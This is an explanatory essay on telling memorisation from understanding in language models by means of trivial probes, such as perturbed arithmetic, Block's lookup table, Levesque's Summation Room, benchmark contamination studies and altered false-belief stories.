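# Telling memorisation from understanding in language models with trivial questions

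## What a trivial-content probe is and what it tests

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web and books, by adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts the next piece of text well. These pieces, called tokens, are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. For example, a model might continue the prompt "The sandwich contains peanut" with "butter and jelly" (Potts, Icard and colleagues, 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*). Later training on sample responses and people's ratings turns this predictor into something that answers questions, as *SoK*, a survey of memorisation, describes (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023). A reasoning model has also been trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

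A language model can answer a question correctly by combining facts or by repeating an answer from its training text, and, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, the reply looks the same in both cases. Suppose the training text contains the facts that Anna is a student of Ben and that Ben is a professor at a certain university. When asked where Anna studies, the model may name the right university because it combined the two facts, or because the answer appeared outright in another document.

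A trivial-content probe is one way to tell the cases apart. It is a question so simple or so arbitrary that answering it needs almost no stored knowledge: a small sum, a string of letters, a two-line story. (Elsewhere in the technical literature a "probe" is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. The probes here are only questions.)

### Parrots and examiners

Alan Turing (1950), in the essay that proposed what people now call the Turing test, described the viva voce, or oral examination, as the usual way to discover whether someone understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its own sonnet, which opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which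 would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

The examiner repeatedly changes one thing in the poem and checks whether the reply changes accordingly. Turing's contrasting example was a machine containing a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on. It could play the poem but couldn't answer even the first follow-up question.

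Turing was answering Geoffrey Jefferson, a surgeon who had said that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it has felt. Turing granted that consciousness is mysterious, but he thought people could judge a machine's answers without solving the mystery. Trivial-content probes rely on the same separation, so their results are not evidence for or against a model feeling anything when it gets a sum right.

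That leaves understanding as an ability: getting the right answer across an open range of cases, including new ones. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, put this into mathematical form. They take a set of questions with a probability distribution over it, and a score S between 0 and 1 for every answer, where 0 marks an answer as ridiculous. A system understands the subject if, for a question q drawn at random and the system's answer a(q),

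E[S(q, a(q))] ≥ PG and P(S(q, a(q)) = 0) ≤ RID.

PG is a passing grade for the average score, for example 0.7, and RID is a very small allowance for ridiculous answers, for example 0.001. The set also includes natural rephrasings of a question, so that a system cannot pass by fitting one wording. The answer "I don't know" may score well on an open problem in mathematics but very badly on 1 + 1.

Checking that a model stays within the allowance for ridiculous answers takes many questions. Even a tester who sees no ridiculous answers needs about 3,000 random questions to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below one in a thousand. Writing that many good questions on medieval law would take months, but a short script can generate 3,000 sums in under a second.

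Potts and colleagues describe one view on which understanding consists of the right verbal abilities, and another on which it requires the right internal representations. Defining understanding as an ability makes it testable, but if the second view is correct, behavioural tests can err in both directions. An unsophisticated model may pass because of gaps in the test, and a model with the right internal structure may fail to show it.

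### From recall to reasoning

Hartmann and colleagues describe memorisation roughly as learning that involves little generalisation, and they acknowledge that nobody has drawn a clear line between the two. Memorisation ranges from word-for-word recall of a passage to recall of something very close to the question, with different names or a different word order. The limiting case is a lookup table, which stores an answer for each possible question and computes nothing.

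Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers, divide the ground into three:

- **Memorisation** is the retrieval of an earlier token sequence almost exactly, and it usually survives only small changes to the surface of the question. Their example is an exam item that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A reader who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" cannot derive it.
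- **Comprehension** is the use of learned associations between tokens, which hold up under paraphrase and minor changes. Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include a race track, the desert and "populated areas". The link between "people" and "populated" is enough.
- **Reasoning** is a search for a connection between the concepts in the question and those in the answer, by way of intermediate concepts. Both the next step and the point at which to stop depend on what the search has turned up so far. The example is a report on a preschool programme, where the reader has to find which of four statements exposes the hole in its argument.

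"Comprehension" in this scheme is much weaker than understanding in the sense above, since an association can produce a right answer without any working. All three routes can also lead to the same answer, which is why the guide treats accuracy alone as poor evidence of reasoning. It favours examining the written steps, though it concedes that they may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. A trivial-content probe varies the question instead and needs no access to the steps.

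The three overlap in practice. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), researchers removed certain components from language models' weights and measured how much of each skill remained. Recitation of memorised text fell to between 3 and 16 per cent of its former level, while logical reasoning stayed at 95 per cent or above. Mathematics fell to between 66 and 74 per cent, lower than the recall of facts without a source text to consult (74 to 86 per cent). Sums, the most obvious kind of trivial content, may therefore depend more on something like memory than is usually assumed.

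### Why the content should be trivial

A wrong answer to a difficult question is hard to interpret. If a model misjudges a point of medieval law, it may have reasoned badly, or it may not know the statute. Leyton-Brown and Shoham hold that there is no understanding without knowledge. That seems right for a subject like history, but it means that a history test measures both at once. Trivial content removes most of the need for knowledge. If a model gets five apples plus three apples wrong, a lack of specialist knowledge can't explain the error.

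Trivial content comes in different kinds, each with its own weakness. Some answers can be computed from the question alone, such as 347 + 286 or the number of vowels in a word. These questions are easy to check and endless in supply. A model may well have memorised the small cases, but we can calculate how many cases a store of memorised answers could cover. Other content is invented, as in "All blickets are red. Tom's toy is a blicket. What colour is Tom's toy?" No document contains facts about blickets, but the form of the puzzle is very old, and a model may match it to examples from training. Everyday content, such as whether an umbrella left at home will keep someone dry, does require knowledge of the world, but knowledge so common that a model is very unlikely to lack it. However, a familiar phrase may trigger its usual answer even where that answer is wrong.

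A model can still get trivial content wrong for more than one reason. Every test has task demands, which are skills it requires besides the one it is meant to measure. A model may add correctly but give the result in the wrong format, or it may make mistakes about the letters in a word because it reads tokens rather than letters.

### Two edits

The basic test uses one question and two perturbations, which are small, controlled changes to the question. One should change the correct answer and the other should not, and the tester checks whether the model's answers follow this pattern.

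Here is a made-up sum: *Mia has 5 apples. She buys 3 more and gives 2 to her brother. How many does she have?* The answer is 6. A pure reciter can only retrieve what it has stored, while a pure reasoner works everything out from the text. In this example, the reciter has stored the original sum.

| Version of the question | Right answer | Pure reciter | Pure reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 6 | 6 |
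| One number changed: Mia buys 4 more | 7 | 6, the stored answer | 7 |
| Wording changed: Omar owns five apples, picks up three at the shop and hands his sister two | 6 | 6 if the match is loose enough, otherwise a miss | 6 |

A model can get the original question right whether it understands the question or has memorised the answer. Changing the number is the more useful test, because a model that memorised the answer and matches questions loosely will still get a reworded version right. Rewording catches models whose recall depends on the exact text. It also serves as a control. If a model fails on both edits, the tester knows that any kind of change causes errors, but cannot yet say that the model was repeating an old answer. The most telling mistake is to give the old answer to the changed question, such as 6 when the correct answer is now 7.

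Actual models fall between the two columns. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes this test on school maths questions in eleven languages. The researchers kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly without writing out its reasoning, because it might have recalled those answers. In English, when a number in the question was changed, the largest of their three models still gave the old answer 32 per cent of the time if it had to answer at once, and 20 per cent of the time if it could write out its steps. On reworded questions, it was right 81 per cent of the time without written steps and 99 per cent with them.

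A model that only recited memorised answers would have repeated the old answer nearly every time, but even one that only reasoned would have scored above zero, because about a tenth of the edited questions kept the same answer. The scores also allow ten tries per question, so a model had ten chances to give the old answer by accident. The researchers conclude that their models partly memorise but mostly recompute, and the figures support that for these models and these sums.

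The choice of edit matters even when the edit should not affect the answer. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports that in three models, changing the number format, such as writing "$5" as "5 dollars", hurt performance more than changing the characters' names. Testing only with new names would have made those models look more robust than they were.

Researchers also corrupt text by increasing amounts to see how a model's performance changes. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) hypothesises that random corruption of even 2 per cent makes performance on memorised text collapse, while performance on other text declines gradually. It illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-4o completing a Shakespeare poem and a BBC text too recent for its training data. The example is suggestive, but Elizabethan verse and modern news also differ in ways unrelated to the training data. For logic puzzles, researchers have gone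 further and based a memorisation score on the comparison between original and altered questions.

Neither edit detects a model that has memorised the method. A model that has learned "add the purchases, subtract the gifts" from thousands of similar sums will handle Mia and Omar equally well. Whether to call that memorisation is partly a matter of taste, though Hartmann and colleagues list algorithms among the things a model can memorise. Detecting it requires a counterfactual task, which is a familiar task with one of its usual rules replaced. If the story says that "buy" means "sell", Mia ends up with no apples, and the learned method gives the wrong result. A viva would also check whether a candidate who can define a concept can use it, and models sometimes fail there too.

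### Contamination

This matters more because testers don't know what a model has read. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways it happens. Web scrapers collect the files of a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. Blog posts and teaching materials discuss the questions and their solutions. Sample questions and answers used for later training include items much like those in the benchmark. Some developers deliberately add test items to raise their models' scores.

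Nwadike and colleagues distinguish between a leak of the test questions and a leak of the task. A model that has seen three school sums of a certain type may have to reason about the fourth. After 10,000, it can answer the next one out of habit, even though that exact sum is new.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how common near copies of test questions are in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They searched a 1 per cent sample of the text from the first stage of training and all of the text from later stages for semantic duplicates. A semantic duplicate is worded differently from a test question, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, had at least one, as did 76 per cent of the problems from CodeForces, a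 programming competition site. None of the standard filters that developers use to remove test questions caught more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates.

The same researchers then trained models on such duplicates, at roughly the rate they had found occurring naturally (4 items in 10,000). Scores on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over short narratives, rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, and they rose on questions whose duplicates the models had not seen. In a separate experiment with heavier exposure, scores on a related benchmark did not rise, but this is a weak control because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that benchmark to begin with.

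That study was possible only because the data were public. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that commercial vendors often do not disclose the sources of their training data. Outsiders have to infer them from the model's behaviour, which sometimes shows that test material leaked into training. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, recount that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, after an audit in which models from several developers reproduced some of the reference solutions. Showing that no leak happened is much harder. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies that found no detector reliable across every type of contamination, level of access and stage of training, though they have a stake in doubting benchmarks because they argue that general machine intelligence is impossible.

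A more recent paper, *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026), supports the review. The researchers ask a model for the next token of a document with and without related text in front of it. Related text tends to help with an unfamiliar document and disrupt recall of a familiar one. On eleven open models with known training data, the method distinguished seen from unseen collections almost perfectly (0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). It failed on five recent models accessed through commercial interfaces. The two Claude models mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and for the other three, material likely to be in training scored about the same as material from 2026. The method failed partly because a strong model already predicts ordinary text so well that extra context changes little. Lau and colleagues add that evidence from outputs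 alone cannot prove that a developer trained on particular data.

For trivial content, contamination of the broader kind is close to certain. Any body of text the size of the web contains many word problems about children with apples, and no filter will remove them all. A tester can still make the particular case new by drawing fresh random numbers, inventing a word, or setting a rule that holds only inside the question. Once a probe is published, it can turn up in the next model's training data, so the tester has to draw new numbers.

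## Adding numbers by looking them up

Turing's recording of a sonnet cannot answer a follow-up question. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagined a recording that could, because it also contains every follow-up question and a reply to each.

The philosopher Block notes that people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. He imagines programmers listing all the ones in which one party replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. An interrogator types a sentence, A. A machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up.

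The machine can reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and credits all the intelligence in its replies to the programmers. He concludes that being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces its replies also matters. He allows that Martians with a very different psychology from ours could be intelligent, and rules out only certain kinds of internal processing.

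Block considers an estimate that the machine would have to store 10^1500 conversations for a one-hour test, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and one imaginable exception refutes a definition. But someone testing a language model wants to know whether that model, on real hardware, is looking up stored answers. The size of the store it would need matters a great deal for that question, and is easiest to work out for sums.

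### The Summation Room

*Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Hector Levesque, 2009) responds to another thought experiment, John Searle's Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions, and his replies pass for a native speaker's. Critics said that the man and the book together understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese. Levesque, a computer scientist, thinks that whether the man would understand depends on what is in the book. Nobody knows what a book for Chinese would have to contain, so he replaces Chinese with addition.

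In the Summation Room, a person who cannot add receives a list of twenty numbers, each ten digits long. Book A has ten billion chapters, each chapter has ten billion sections, and so on, twenty levels deep. The first number on the list gives the chapter, the second gives the section, and the twentieth leads to the sum. Levesque agrees with Searle that this person isn't adding, and wouldn't be adding even after memorising the whole book.

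But Book A needs 10^200 entries. Even if the universe had 10^100 atoms, as Levesque generously assumes, each atom would have to hold 10^100 sums. A partial copy with 10^20 entries would have only a 1 in 10^180 chance of covering a randomly chosen list, so a single right answer to a random list would almost rule out a book of that size.

Book B is a pamphlet containing a small table and four procedures:

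1. PROC1 takes two digits and finds their two-digit sum in a 10 × 10 table.
2. PROC2 adds one digit to a three-digit running total. It uses PROC1 three times, for the units, the tens and the hundreds.
3. PROC3 goes down a column of digits and gives each one to PROC2.
4. PROC4 takes the columns from right to left. It writes down the last digit of each column's total and carries the rest into the next column. At the leftmost column it writes down the whole total.

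Here are the same procedures on a smaller sum, 47 + 85 + 96. Each row of the table is one use of PROC2.

| Column | Total so far | Next digit | Units look-up | Tens look-up | Hundreds look-up | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 000 | 7 | 7 and 0: 07 | 0 and 0: 00 | 0 and 0: 00 | 007 |
| Units | 007 | 5 | 5 and 7: 12 | 1 and 0: 01 | 0 and 0: 00 | 012 |
| Units | 012 | 6 | 6 and 2: 08 | 0 and 1: 01 | 0 and 0: 00 | 018 |
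| Tens | 001 | 4 | 4 and 1: 05 | 0 and 0: 00 | 0 and 0: 00 | 005 |
| Tens | 005 | 8 | 8 and 5: 13 | 1 and 0: 01 | 0 and 0: 00 | 013 |
| Tens | 013 | 9 | 9 and 3: 12 | 1 and 1: 02 | 0 and 0: 00 | 022 |

After the units column, the person writes down 8 and carries 01, so the tens column starts at 001. At the end, they write 022 in front of the 8 and return 0228. The full task, with twenty ten-digit numbers, takes 600 look-ups in the same 100-entry table.

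Levesque holds that a person who memorises Book B has learnt to add. They may not realise it, since the pamphlet never mentions arithmetic, but the method is close to what children learn at school. Book B also relies on a memorised table, so the use of stored answers can't be why memorising Book A doesn't count as learning to add.

Levesque uses two more books to test whether the size of the table matters. Book D works like Book B but takes the digits two at a time, with a 100 × 100 table, which is ordinary addition in base 100. Book C comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. That is 10^20 answers, which Levesque puts at the limit of what anyone could build in 2009. The person uses the device to add each number on the list to a running total and keeps track of the carries. Levesque counts this as addition too, in base ten billion.

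If the room only ever had to add two ten-digit numbers, the person could get the whole answer from the device in one step, and Levesque would not call that adding. The one-step method doesn't suggest how to add a third number. Strictly speaking, Book B handles only lists of twenty, but one more page would extend it to lists of any length, which is why Levesque says we credit its user with addition as a courtesy. He writes that "size matters" because a person can get every answer right on a small enough task without the general skill.

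He argues that the only way to add twenty numbers without looking up the whole answer is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. If that works for any list, we would call it addition, however odd the method. He compares this to a fast way of multiplying long numbers, discovered in 1962, which is still multiplication even though it looks nothing like the school method. His argument is about what we would call addition and doesn't prove that no other method exists, but it is hard to think of a counterexample.

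Levesque then returns to Chinese, asking why we should suppose that anyone could fake an unrestricted conversation if nobody can fake a twelve-digit answer to a one-page question. I find this step less secure, because a conversation, unlike a sum with one right answer, leaves room for vague replies and changes of subject.

### Which sums fit in a table

A table for adding *m* numbers of *n* digits each needs 10^(*mn*) entries, so doubling the number of digits squares the number of entries. The last column below counts only the space for the answers, packed as tightly as possible.

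| Sum | Entries | Space for the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two 2-digit numbers | 10,000 | 10 kilobytes |
| Two 3-digit numbers | 1 million | 1.4 megabytes |
| Three 3-digit numbers | 1 billion | 1.5 gigabytes |
| Two 6-digit numbers | 10^12 | 2.6 terabytes |
| Two 10-digit numbers | 10^20 | about 440 million terabytes |
| Twenty 10-digit numbers | 10^200 | more than the universe could hold |

Since 347 + 286 and 286 + 347 have the same answer, a table of sums of two numbers could store each pair once and save nearly half the space, but this changes little. A language model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. All the sums of two three-digit numbers would take up less than a millionth of that, so a right answer to 347 + 286 is no evidence against the model having memorised it. The table for six-digit numbers would not fit in the model, even if the model stored nothing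 else.

A tester can use two twenty-digit numbers instead of Levesque's twenty numbers, because two already give 10^40 possible sums. The digits should be random, because people don't choose the sums they write down at random. A model could store 2,000,000 + 3,000,000 and many other round cases without being able to add seven-digit numbers in general. The tester also has to switch off any tools. Levesque bars the person in the room from using a calculator or phoning a friend, and a model that can run code has the equivalent of both.

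A wrong answer to a long sum is harder to interpret. The model may have only memorised answers, or it may have learned the method and made a mistake at, say, the fourteenth digit, as people do.

### How little conversation it takes

A tester sees a few hundred answers at most, and Block's machine would get all of them right. Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, argues that we can still learn a lot from such a sample about the questions nobody asked. He compares sampling to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 out of 100 land on red, red very probably covers more than half the board.

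Suppose a tester draws *k* questions at random. A machine that can answer fewer than half of all possible questions has a chance below e^(−*k*/16) of getting more than three quarters of the test questions right. That is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A machine that scores above three quarters can therefore almost certainly answer at least half of all possible questions. If it works from memory, it must have stored those answers, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

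Shieber then estimates how much the universe could store. He assumes one bit in every region of the smallest size that makes physical sense, which gives 10^184 bits, and rounds this up to 10^200. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of possible conversations passes 10^200 at around 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if he has underestimated the universe's capacity by a thousand orders of magnitude, the number of possible conversations would exceed it at about 800 words.

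A machine the size of the universe would also be very slow to answer, because stored replies would have to travel so far. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) accounts for this delay, which reduces the longest conversation a memorising machine could get through from 37 seconds to 27. For a machine with a one-mile radius and a more realistic storage density of one terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds.

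Block anticipated a similar argument, that the definition of intelligence could also require the system to avoid an exponential explosion. He replied that this concedes his point, because the new condition concerns what goes on inside the system. Shieber agrees that it does, but argues that an ordinary test, conducted from outside, can show whether a machine meets the condition, given very weak assumptions about physics. Block also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the whole table could fit inside a head. Shieber answers that current physics limits the information in a region however finely its matter divides.

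I think Shieber has the better argument about testing, but Block's point about the concept still stands, and Shieber doesn't claim otherwise. He has ruled out one way of passing the test without intelligence and leaves open whether there are others.

### A table made from a program

Drew McDermott (2013) is one of the few people who discuss Block's machine without accepting that it is unintelligent. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, he estimates that the table for an hour's conversation would need about 10^17,500 entries, many more than Block estimated, and asks where such a table could come from. If people wrote the replies, he says, the judge is in effect talking to those people after a delay, and the machine shouldn't be in the contest.

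The other way is to start with a program that models a person's mind and rewrite it mechanically. Programmers already use software that replaces a repeated loop with the same steps written out one after another, so that the program runs faster. McDermott takes this to an extreme by giving the program a separate branch for every possible first question, with the reply worked out in advance. He does the same for every second question within each branch, and continues until the branches cover the whole hour of conversation. The result is an enormous list of the form "if the judge has typed this, print that", which is Block's table. No step changes the program's behaviour, and no step seems to be the one that removes its intelligence. McDermott concludes that if the original program had mental states, we cannot simply assume that the table has none. The argument assumes that a program could model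 a mind.

The same thing can be done with sums. Running Book B on all 10^200 lists and writing down the results would produce Book A. But Book A is much harder to extend. Coping with a twenty-first number takes a small change to Book B, but ten billion times as many entries in Book A. McDermott acknowledges a loss of this kind when he describes the table as having a shorter lifespan than the program, but he treats it as a detail. The loss is central if understanding is an ability that covers an open range of cases.

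His argument does show that memorising an answer doesn't rule out being able to work it out. Most adults know by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 and could also calculate it. A model that retrieves the answer to a small sum may likewise be able to add, but the only way to find out is to test it on a sum too large to have been memorised.

### Scoring a system by its size

In April 2026 a physicist proposed a formula that builds size into the definition of intelligence. Kang-Sin Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, scores a system S by

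I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S),

where N is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce for different inputs, and C is the length in bits of a full description of the system. Outputs count as independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict another.

A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so C is 700. The logarithm of 100 is 6.6, so the score is 6.6/700, or about 0.01. The school method for long multiplication needs the same table and, by Choi's estimate, about 100 bits of rules, so C is 800. For two numbers of *n* digits there are 10^(2*n*) possible questions, and the score is 6.6*n*/800. For single digits the score is 0.008, slightly below that of the table alone, but it rises to 0.08 for ten digits and 8 for a thousand. A larger table scores lower because each new entry lengthens the description.

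A single score therefore can't separate memorisation from knowledge, so Choi bases his distinction on how the score changes. A system memorises if its description has to grow with its output, and it knows a subject if the description stays fixed while the number of outputs grows without limit. This is close to Levesque's idea of general competence, but the two seem to disagree about a case that matters for neural networks. An electronic circuit built to add numbers of a fixed width needs more parts for longer numbers, so Choi says that it computes sums without knowing addition. Levesque is willing to say that any method understands addition if it adapts easily to longer lists, and he would presumably say the same of the circuit.

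Choi classes language models as systems that know, because their weights stay fixed while they can go on producing text. I don't think this shows whether a particular model can add. By Choi's own account, the score doesn't depend on whether the outputs are correct, so a model that produced endless wrong sums could score as well as one that got them right. Choi also counts pairs of numbers as though each had its own product, although 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 are both 12. This affects the score but not how it grows.

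### Networks are not tables

Block suggested that a smaller machine might manage with a few stored conversations and a bag of tricks. McDermott objects that "tricks" could cover any programming technique, and that a machine full of them is no longer the trivial table the argument depended on. A trained network raises the same difficulty because it holds weights instead of a list of answers. The size of Book A doesn't rule out the possibility that the network compresses what it has read and interpolates, estimating unfamiliar answers from familiar ones nearby.

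A model can answer some short sums by interpolating from sums it has memorised, but this doesn't work for long ones. Suppose it has stored 350 + 290 = 640 and has to answer 347 + 286. An answer close to 640 will be about the right size, but its last digit will probably be wrong. If the model corrects the stored answer exactly, by subtracting 3 and then 4, it is doing arithmetic. It might also combine a rough estimate with a memorised fact about final digits. The total is around 630, and 7 + 6 ends in 3, so the answer is 633. Researchers who traced addition inside one model found something similar. This method works for short numbers, but in a long sum neither the estimate nor the last digit determines the digits in the middle. Long random sums are therefore a good test for interpolation as well as storage, provided that the tester marks every digit.

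Outside arithmetic, it is less clear whether language models look up their answers. Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends the view that some of their behaviour depends on representations, as an alternative to the view that they are look-up tables with an element of chance. By representations he means internal states that carry information about something and help cause the model's reliable behaviour towards it.

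One of his examples is a small model that researchers trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They left a quarter of the possible game tree out of the training data, so a literal table would have had no entries for the missing positions. The model still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time on ordinary games, compared with 99.99 per cent for a model trained without the gap.

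In another experiment, researchers gave a language model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random pairings. The researchers then rotated the scheme so that every code had a new name but the distances between colours stayed the same, and the model scored 36 per cent. It can't have read those pairings before, but it could have interpolated from the sixty examples, so the result is stronger evidence against a stored list of colours than against interpolation.

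Yetman says such tests are suggestive enough to make the look-up view very implausible in these cases, but "not necessarily diagnostic" of representations. To establish that a model uses a representation, researchers would have to alter the internal state and check that the behaviour changes to match. He also considers the reply that models retrieve approximate matches. A translation program that has stored "kitten" might handle the new word "kitty" by matching pairs of letters, and output the French *chaton*. Yetman answers that the stored letter patterns are themselves representations, so this is one way of filling in his account. That seems fair, but it makes his conclusion weaker than it first sounds, because a system that matches pairs of letters has representations in his sense even though it contains very little information about cats.

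The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner take Block's machine as a warning for the study of language models that a good performance doesn't by itself reveal the process behind it. Constant Bonard replies that finer-grained tests could expose a machine of that kind. No test within the hour could expose the machine exactly as Block defined it, because its list already includes a sensible reply to every test. But Bonard's reply is a good one for anything that fits in a data centre, because anything that small has gaps. For sums, a finer-grained test might make a small change to the question that has a large effect on the answer. The answer to 38,461,999,996 + 3 is 38,461,999,999. Changing the 3 to a 4 changes seven digits of the answer, so a model that only stays close to the answer it knows will get most of those digits wrong.

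## Stories about a mislabelled bag

A small change to a story can reverse the correct answer to a question about it, just as a small change to a sum can. Suppose Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She will think the bag contains chocolate. If the bag is transparent, she can see the popcorn and will know the label is wrong.

Psychologists use stories like the first one to study theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2024) describes the two best-known versions. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. The examiner asks a child where Sally will look for the marble, where it really is and where it was at the start. Sally didn't see Anne move it, so she will look in the basket. In the Smarties test,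 the child learns that a container holds something unexpected, such as sweets in a crayon box, and has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will think is there.

Psychologists call these false-belief tests because the character believes something that the child knows to be false. Children develop the ability to pass them between the ages of about four and six, according to Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The stories require very little knowledge, so they are useful as trivial questions for testing language models.

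In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski rewrote both tests as short texts for language models. He gave the models a story and the start of a sentence, and recorded the probability of each possible ending. After the story of the opaque bag, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 per cent as the ending of "She believes that the bag is full of". For a sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, it gave "popcorn" 100 per cent, so it distinguished her belief from the facts. It also passed a version of the Sally–Anne test in which John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 98 per cent as the place where John thinks the cat is.

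Kosinski concluded that the best models did about as well as nine-year-olds. He argued that either the tests are valid and language models have theory of mind, or the models don't have it and psychologists need to rethink the tests they give to children. He accepted the first option.

Contamination was an obvious worry, because the tests are famous. For the version of the study published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) also included newly written false-belief stories, and each of the three main models answered nearly all of them correctly. New stories rule out word-for-word recall, but a model could still have memorised the plot, in which somebody misses a change and goes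 on believing what was true before, or believes a wrong label.

### Eight small changes

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested this with the same model and method, but changed Kosinski's stories so that the usual answer was no longer right. The last two columns of the table show how much probability GPT-3.5 still gave to the old answer. The first is for a sentence about what the character believes or thinks. The second is for a less direct sentence, either "She loves eating", after Sam is delighted to find the bag, or one about where the character will look for the cat.

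| Change to the story | What the character should think | Old answer: belief | Old answer: less direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | She can't tell | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she believes has told her that the bag contains popcorn | Popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | In the second container | 94% | 90% |
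| The cat is *on* the basket and then *on* the box | On the box | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | In the box | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | In the box | 99% | 54% |

The old answer was likelier in fifteen of the sixteen cases. The exception was the less direct sentence about the transparent bag, where "popcorn" was likelier, at 58 per cent. Ullman had originally reported a failure there too, but he later found that his prompt had an extra space before "Sam finds the bag", which was enough to make "chocolate" likelier.

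Some of the failures are easier to excuse than others. If Sam can't read and can't see into the bag, neither food is a good way to finish the sentence. John might not notice a cat in a transparent box as he walks in. But Ullman found the same errors when the story said John looked carefully around the room, and when the cat's tail was sticking out of an opaque box.

The question about Mark is the hardest to dismiss, because it adds no glass, phone calls or friends. Mark put the cat in the box himself. Ullman suggests that the model may have learned from many Sally–Anne stories that people look for things where they aren't. The wording still isn't perfect, since the story says that John and Mark don't know what happened in the room while they were away. But overall, the model keeps giving the original answer after the question has changed, which is the pattern a tester looks for when changing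 a number in a sum.

### One failure against a hundred successes

Ullman thinks the eight failures should count for more than a long list of successes, and gives an example from arithmetic. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly, but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99 per cent, but that doesn't show it has learned to multiply. It could have taken all the small products from a memorised table, so its failure on the large one is better evidence of whether it can multiply than the hundred correct answers put together.

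Ullman also argues that researchers should start from a strong presumption that a model does not have theory of mind. People see faces in clouds and have attributed intentions to the wind, so they are likely to see a mind in a fluent machine whether or not it has one. He still believes that any human mental ability could in principle run on a computer.

Ullman also rejects Kosinski's dilemma. A psychologist can trust the test for children and still doubt a machine that passes it, because we know more about children than how they answer the test. Children take in far less language than a model does, and we have reason to think that they are built differently. Ullman would still allow for this doubt even if future models passed all his variations.

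The arithmetic example is persuasive, but it doesn't justify treating every failure as decisive. Many people who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. Shapira and colleagues are stricter than Ullman and hold that a model which fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. By that standard, one careless mistake would disqualify a person too. A failure is informative if it happens reliably and the missing ability best explains it.

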